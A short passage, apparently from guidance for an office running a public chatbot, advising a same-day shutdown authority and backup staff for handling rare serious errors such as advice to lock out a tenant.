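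A random sample can easily miss rare but serious errors, so the office should also have a rule for responding to a single serious error, such as an answer that tells a landlord to lock out a tenant. The office must name someone with the authority to switch the chatbot off the same day, and keep enough staff to answer questions while it is off.
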